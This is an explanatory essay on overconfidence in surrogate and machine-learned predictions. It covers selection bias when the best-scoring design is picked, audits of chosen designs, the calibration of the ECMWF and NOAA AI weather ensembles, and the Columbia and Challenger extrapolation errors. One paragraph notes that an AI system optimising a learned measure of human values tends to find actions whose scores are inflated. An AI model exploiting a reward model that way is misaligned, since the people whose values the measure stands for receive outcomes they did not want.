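In design work, the engineer often picks the best of many candidates, and this creates a further problem even if the surrogate is perfectly calibrated on random ones. Suppose that many cars all have a true drag coefficient of 0.300 and that a surrogate predicts each with an independent, normally distributed error of σ = 0.004. The car with the lowest prediction is the one with the most flattering error:

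| Cars compared | Average error for the chosen car | Chance that its 95% interval contains the true drag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | −0.006 | 78% |
| 100 | −0.010 | 8% |
| 1,000 | −0.013 | practically 0% |

Real differences between the cars reduce the effect. If true drag varies with a standard deviation of τ, on average a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the chosen car's apparent advantage is real. With τ = 0.010, that share is 86%, and the best-looking of 1,000 cars is 0.030 better than average instead of the predicted 0.035. As a search narrows to designs that are nearly equally good, τ shrinks and prediction errors influence the choice more. A Gaussian process with the right prior allows for this by pulling its predictions towards the prior mean, but with the wrong prior it can pull them too little.

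Selection also favours error bars that are too narrow. In a hypothetical set of unacceptable cars, each has a true drag of 0.305, and the surrogate's prediction error has a standard deviation of σ = 0.004. The stated σ is correct for half of the cars and 0.002 for the other half. A car passes if the top of its 95% interval lies below 0.300. About 95% of the unacceptable cars that pass come from the half with the understated σ.

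Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that for a surrogate with unbiased errors of size σ, the expected over-prediction at the chosen design is at most 2σ√(ln N) for N candidates, and that it can grow in proportion to √(ln N). They also show that this problem may not show up in accuracy scores. For example, a surrogate might evaluate 1,000 designs, half of them worth 1 and half worth nothing, and be exactly right except that it gives one worthless design a value of 1.1. Its R², the usual measure of how much of the variation a model accounts for, is 0.995, but an engineer who picks the design with the highest predicted value will get a worthless one.

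### Testing the designs that the surrogate picks

Ma and Zhao propose an audit that imitates the actual choice. The engineer draws a random pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to choose one, and evaluates that candidate along with a fresh one. The engineer repeats this many times and calculates the share of rounds in which the fresh candidate was clearly better.

They tested this on 432 surrogates for three tasks: tuning two kinds of machine-learning model and choosing the architecture of a neural network. They had the true result for all 17,353 candidates, so they knew how much worse each surrogate's choice was than the best available. With 120 rounds, the audit's rank correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across tasks and training data, compared with 0.33 to 0.80 for R². The gap was widest for network architectures when the surrogates had learned only from the worse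 half of the candidates, with 0.80 for the audit and 0.33 for R². With many more rounds, the audit's correlation in that case reached 0.97, but by then the audit was nearly a direct measurement of the shortfall.

Checking random candidates did not show how often the chosen ones would be overrated. Two surrogates of the same type, trained in the same way, each overrated about 25% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. When each was used to choose from 1,000 candidates, the choice was never overrated with one surrogate and always overrated with the other. Conformal prediction had the same weakness. A lower limit meant to fail for 20% of designs did so for random designs but failed for up to 99% of chosen ones. Limits based on chosen designs, with the same number of evaluations, failed at most 15% of the time.

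In one tuning task, a surrogate trained only on the worse half of the candidates predicted a score of 0.43 for its choice, which actually scored 0.34. That choice fell short of the best candidate by 38% of the full range of scores. Evaluating a surrogate's choices before accepting them catches such overestimates and can still save work. In a search over network architectures, this approach took 25 times fewer evaluations than random drawing to find a design in the top 1%. In a search for 100 designs, it took 14 times fewer, counting the evaluations needed for training and auditing. The advantage would be smaller against a better search method than random drawing. Ma and Zhao also develop ModelAssay, free software for running such audits, but have not tested the audit on a physical engineering problem.

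AI alignment researchers raise the same concern about learned measures of what people value. If an AI system searches for the action that scores highest on such a measure, it will tend to find actions whose scores are too high, often in situations unlike the measure's training data. Error bars could signal this, but a strong enough search may also find actions for which the error bars are too narrow.

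Chosen designs can be audited only if someone can evaluate them safely. For a waste store, engineers can check the layouts the surrogate ranks highest against the full simulation, and about 300 checks without a failure would support a failure rate below 1%. They cannot check the simulation against how real rock behaves over a million years, so the audit would not detect any error that the simulation and the surrogate share.

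## Records of models in use, with and without a chance to correct them

Weather forecasters, unlike the designers of a waste store, can compare their predictions with what happens. If a forecast's error bars were too narrow, the forecasting centre can widen the next ones. Centres in Europe and the United States now run machine-learned models alongside physics-based ones and publish comparisons of stated uncertainty with actual error.

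Space shuttle engineers had no chance to try again if they judged wrongly. Their models were statistical, not machine-learned, but like users of a learned surrogate, they had to judge a case far outside their data.

### Checking an ensemble against the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two forecasting systems side by side. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) solves the equations of atmospheric physics, while the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network trained on weather records since 1979. The ensemble version of AIFS went into operation on 1 July 2025.

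Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, all members of the AIFS ensemble come from one network (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). The 50 main members start from slightly different conditions, and random noise inside the network drives them further apart. The training loss is the CRPS, calculated from two members at a time, so the network learns how far apart the members should be. Earlier weather networks, trained to minimise squared error, produced forecasts that were too smooth, which left too little difference between the members.

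Forecasters call the standard deviation of the members the spread. If the real weather behaves like one more member, the spread should almost equal the typical error of the ensemble average. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give the exact relation for n members:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{MSE}] = \frac{n+1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]$$

MSE is the mean squared error of the ensemble average, and S² is the variance of the members. The factor allows for the chance error in an average of only n members. It raises the expected error by 1% for 50 members and by 10% for five.

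The rank histogram is the ensemble version of the PIT histogram. Forecasters sort the 50 members and record which of the 51 slots between and beyond them contains the observed value. Each slot should get about 2% of the cases. If the members have only half the spread they should, each end slot gets about 14%.

### Too narrow at the ground, too wide higher up

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, checked both ECMWF ensembles against wind speeds at 9,246 weather stations over 79 days in autumn 2025. This gave roughly 700,000 forecasts for each number of days ahead. However, neighbouring stations share the same weather, and one autumn is a small sample of seasons.

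Both ensembles were strongly overconfident. Their rank histograms were clearly U-shaped, and the one for AIFS was further from flat. The overconfidence was smaller in forecasts further ahead, because the members had more time to diverge. Both ensembles had a worse CRPS than a forecast that reused the last 50 wind speeds recorded at the station.

Other evaluations found different faults, or none. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reported the results for IFS in the winter of 2024–25. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* covers temperature at a height of about 1.5 km. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) compared the two systems near the ground.

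| Ensemble | Quantity | Spread compared with error |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Wind at stations | much too small |
| IFS | Wind at stations | too small, but less so |
| AIFS | Temperature about 1.5 km up, 2 to 8 days ahead | too large |
| IFS | Temperature about 1.5 km up, northern winter | too small |
| IFS | Height of the 500 hPa pressure level, northern winter | very good match |
| AIFS | Temperature 2 m above ground, 5 days ahead | closer match than IFS |

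Any single verdict on whether AIFS is overconfident would therefore be wrong for some users. Lang and Magnusson think the excess spread higher up likely arises because AIFS starts its ensemble members from the same altered conditions as IFS, and ECMWF sized those alterations to suit IFS. AIFS makes smaller errors at those heights, so it probably needs smaller alterations.

Part of the shortfall at the stations comes from comparing area forecasts with point measurements. An AIFS forecast describes a patch of land about 30 km across, while a station measures the wind at one point. Suppose the spread and the error for the patch are both 1 m/s, and the wind at the station differs from the patch average by a further 1 m/s, independently. The error at the station is then 1.41 m/s, and the 95% intervals contain only 83% of the measurements. The ensemble is calibrated for the patch, but its error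 bars are too narrow for planning crane work beside the station.

Haiden and colleagues compared spread with error in bins, as the ENCE does, to test whether ensemble spread also distinguishes days that are easy to forecast from hard ones. One day ahead, the spread of the physics-based ensembles predicted only moderately well which forecasts would have large errors. By day six, spread tracked error well.

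### How forecasters correct the spread

Kocsis and Baran corrected the wind forecasts with a standard method that replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution, cut off at zero because wind speed cannot be negative. Its centre and width depend on the members' average f̄ and variance S²:

$$\mu = a + b^2\bar f, \qquad \sigma^2 = c^2 + d^2 S^2$$

The numbers a and b correct bias, while c and d correct the spread. For each station, the researchers chose the four values that gave the lowest CRPS over the previous 60 days and refitted them as the window moved forward.

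The constant c increases the spread most in forecasts whose members are closest together. With c = 1.2 m/s and d = 1, a spread of 0.8 m/s becomes 1.44 m/s, an increase of 80%, while a spread of 2 m/s grows by only 17%. The constant can also account for the difference between a patch of land and a point, which the members cannot represent.

After correction, both systems beat forecasts that reused recent observations for up to 11 days ahead. Most of the difference between the two systems disappeared, but some overconfidence remained. A second method, which predicted quantiles for groups of similar stations, produced flatter histograms but a worse CRPS over the first week.

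A short window adapts quickly to a new season, but 30 days gave unstable results for forecasts more than ten days ahead. Even in a 60-day window, very high winds could distort a station's fit so badly that the researchers had to penalize extreme parameter values. Two months at one station will usually include few severe storms, so the correction is based on little evidence about the winds that do the most damage.

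The ensembles themselves are weak at forecasting rare extremes. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. According to Lang and Magnusson, both ECMWF ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the heaviest rain, AIFS more severely. They suggest that AIFS's coarser grid is one cause.

Centres can also change how an ensemble produces its spread. ECMWF did this for IFS in November 2024, and the extra spread near the ground contributed to a 12% better CRPS for one-day forecasts of northern winter winds. Forecasters then noticed that individual members sometimes gave rather extreme scenarios, so ECMWF expects to reduce the spread again somewhat. Kocsis and Baran tested IFS after the upgrade and still found it overconfident at weather stations.

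*Understanding Similarities and Differences Between Data-Driven AI Model-Based and Physics Model-Based Ensemble* (2025) describes an ensemble that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) built from GraphCast, a network developed by Google DeepMind. Varying only the starting conditions gave too little spread, the opposite of AIFS's problem, so the developers gave each of 30 members its own version of the network's weights. In two test cases, the ensemble was still overconfident for about the first ten days, much like NOAA's physics-based one.

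NOAA then pooled 31 members from the network with 31 from the physics model. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that the pooled ensemble did better than either ensemble alone on several measures, including the ratio of spread to error. This is likely because a network and a physics model share fewer errors than 31 versions of one network do. But the pooled forecasts of hurricane intensity were worse than those of the physics model alone.

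### A distribution shift with a known date

Weather networks can lose accuracy when their inputs change. AIFS takes its starting conditions from IFS, which ECMWF planned to upgrade in May 2026. When ECMWF researchers ran the first version of AIFS on experimental data from the upgraded IFS, its forecasts got worse. According to ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026), they trained a second version partly on that data and put it into service with the upgraded IFS on 12 May.

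ECMWF could do this because it caused the shift itself and had data from the new conditions before they arrived. Slower changes do not arrive on a set date. Haiden and colleagues observed that the lead of machine-learned forecasts over physics-based ones tends to shrink over time unless developers retrain the networks on recent data. Routine verification can expose such a decline. In June 2026, the US National Weather Service added NOAA's machine-learned models to its verification websites.

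### When the spread matches but the forecast is wrong

Frequent checks help only if they can detect miscalibration. Dirkson and Buehner, of Canada's weather service, showed that an ensemble can pass both the spread comparison and the rank histogram and still give wrong probabilities.

In one of their simulated cases, every member exaggerates the weather, with departures from the seasonal average that are twice as large as they should be. The correlation between any two members, and between each member and the truth, is 0.9. For a large ensemble, with the real weather's standard deviation as the unit, the results are as follows:

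| | Spread | Error of the ensemble average |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Random noise added until spread matches error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every departure from the average halved | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The original ensemble looks overconfident because its spread is smaller than its error and its histogram is U-shaped. Adding spread flattens the histogram, but it leaves the error unchanged and makes the error bars three times as wide as necessary. The right correction removes most of the error, so it can halve the spread.

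Canada's operational ensemble, which is physics-based, had a similar problem. In its five-day summer temperature forecasts for the southeastern United States, the members varied too much, yet their spread matched the error once the researchers had removed the average bias, and the histogram was nearly flat. Even so, the ensemble gave too high a probability to unusually hot days. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking the average, variance and correlation separately, which would have exposed the fault.

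### Columbia: a margin learned from small pieces

A piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Earlier engineers had fitted the formula to tests with far smaller pieces of debris. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the prediction because they thought the formula tended to overestimate damage. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

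Here the model's prediction was alarming, and the engineers were overconfident in how they corrected it. By calling the formula conservative, they were predicting that it overstated the danger. They had some evidence for this from small pieces, but none from a piece of this size. In effect, they took a correction from one range of inputs and applied it to another, as a designer would by fitting a scale factor to fastbacks and using it on estates. Because the correction made the danger look smaller, a mistake in it could only add to the risk.

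The accident board later concluded that NASA's tools, "including the Crater model, are inadequate" for evaluating such damage, according to the findings published by Spaceflight Now. The National Academies describe the general principle that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, depends on conditions of use resembling those its designers considered.

Better error bars on Crater might not have saved the crew, because Crater modeled the tiles, and the board found that the foam had fatally damaged the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. Tests showed that the panels were much more resistant to impacts than their specifications required, but that margin was not enough for this piece of foam.

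Past flights had made foam seem less dangerous than it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. A run of 65 such flights without a disaster would rule out only disaster rates above about 4.5% per flight. It would be even weaker evidence about the danger of a large piece hitting a vulnerable spot, because that did not happen on most of those flights.

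### Challenger: a launch colder than the data

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle Challenger's solid rocket boosters, and rubber seals less well when cold. The forecast temperature for the launch on 28 January 1986 was 31 °F (about −1 °C), far below that of any earlier flight.

Engineers and managers discussed the launch in a three-hour teleconference the night before. A University of Waterloo teaching sheet, which draws on a 1989 article by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, uses the episode to show the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. The discussion relied on flights with damaged O-rings, and among those alone the damage had no clear relation to temperature. The flights without damage had all been in warmer weather, so leaving them out hid the trend. Managers approved the launch, an O-ring seal failed, and the seven people on board died.

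Dalal and colleagues analysed the data that had been available before the launch. They used logistic regression, a statistical model in which the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta t$$

Here p is the probability of damage, t is the temperature, and α and β are estimated from the earlier flights. There was strong evidence that temperature had an effect. Combining the regression with a wider risk assessment gave an estimated probability of catastrophic O-ring failure of at least 13% at 31 °F and at least 2% at 60 °F (about 16 °C). NASA managers had put the risk of a fatal accident at 1 in 100,000.

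The 13% is also an extrapolation, because it assumes the line continues unchanged below the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Dalal and colleagues allowed for uncertainty by deriving a distribution for the probability, with a mean of at least 16% and a median of at least 13%, but both figures come from the same data. The decision did not require a precise estimate, because even a 1% risk would have been a strong reason to postpone when seven lives were at stake and the launch could wait for warmer weather. Nobody had data from cold launches that could rule out such a risk.

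The analysis also benefited from hindsight, though less than it might seem. The statisticians knew which part had failed when they chose what to study, and so did a National Academies committee that used the O-rings as an example of risk assessment in its review of shuttle safety. But the people in the teleconference had already argued about temperature, so the statisticians did not have to discover that it mattered.

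### What two accidents can establish

The Columbia and Challenger accidents show how experienced engineers can misjudge a prediction outside the range of their data, but we can't tell from them how often this happens. Suppose engineers in one industry extrapolate 100 times and one attempt in ten ends in disaster, while engineers in another extrapolate 10,000 times and one attempt in a thousand does. Each industry would have about ten disasters, so a list of accidents would look the same for both, even though the risk per extrapolation is 100 times higher in the first.

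The Columbia investigation found another faulty extrapolation, which would probably have stayed unknown if the shuttle had landed safely. It concerned the bolt catchers, which hold on to fragments of the explosive bolts when the boosters separate. NASA had certified them by extrapolating from an analysis of similar but not identical catchers, without testing the hardware that flew. When the board had a few of them tested, they lacked the required safety margin. The board blamed foam, not the bolt catchers, for the fatal damage to the wing.

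Accidents also have several causes, so an analyst who attributes one to "model error" is choosing among them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that investigators who stop at technical flaws and individual mistakes encourage a false belief that the problem is solved. It traced the accident partly to NASA's history and culture, which a better formula for foam damage would not have changed.

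### Failures that leave no public record

Investigators may have far fewer records for a machine-learned regression model in an ordinary company. Many systems don't need to store an error bar once someone has acted on the prediction. If the company kept the prediction but not its σ, nobody can calculate a standardised residual. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons not to publish their failures, and investigators who find a broken sensor or a worn part may never examine the model's intervals.

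A single large error would prove little, even with a complete record of that prediction. If the errors are normally distributed and σ is correct, a model that makes 10,000 predictions a year will still be wrong by more than three standard deviations about 27 times. An accident may lead investigators to one of those 27. To find out whether σ was too small, they need all 10,000 predictions, with the outcome and model version for each.

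When a wide interval leads an engineer to reject a design, nobody builds it, and its true performance stays unknown. The log then contains outcomes only for designs that looked safe. As with any designs chosen by a surrogate, their 95% intervals can contain the true value less than 95% of the time, even if the model is calibrated overall. To tell this selection effect from real overconfidence, the company would have to simulate or test a random sample of the designs it rejected.
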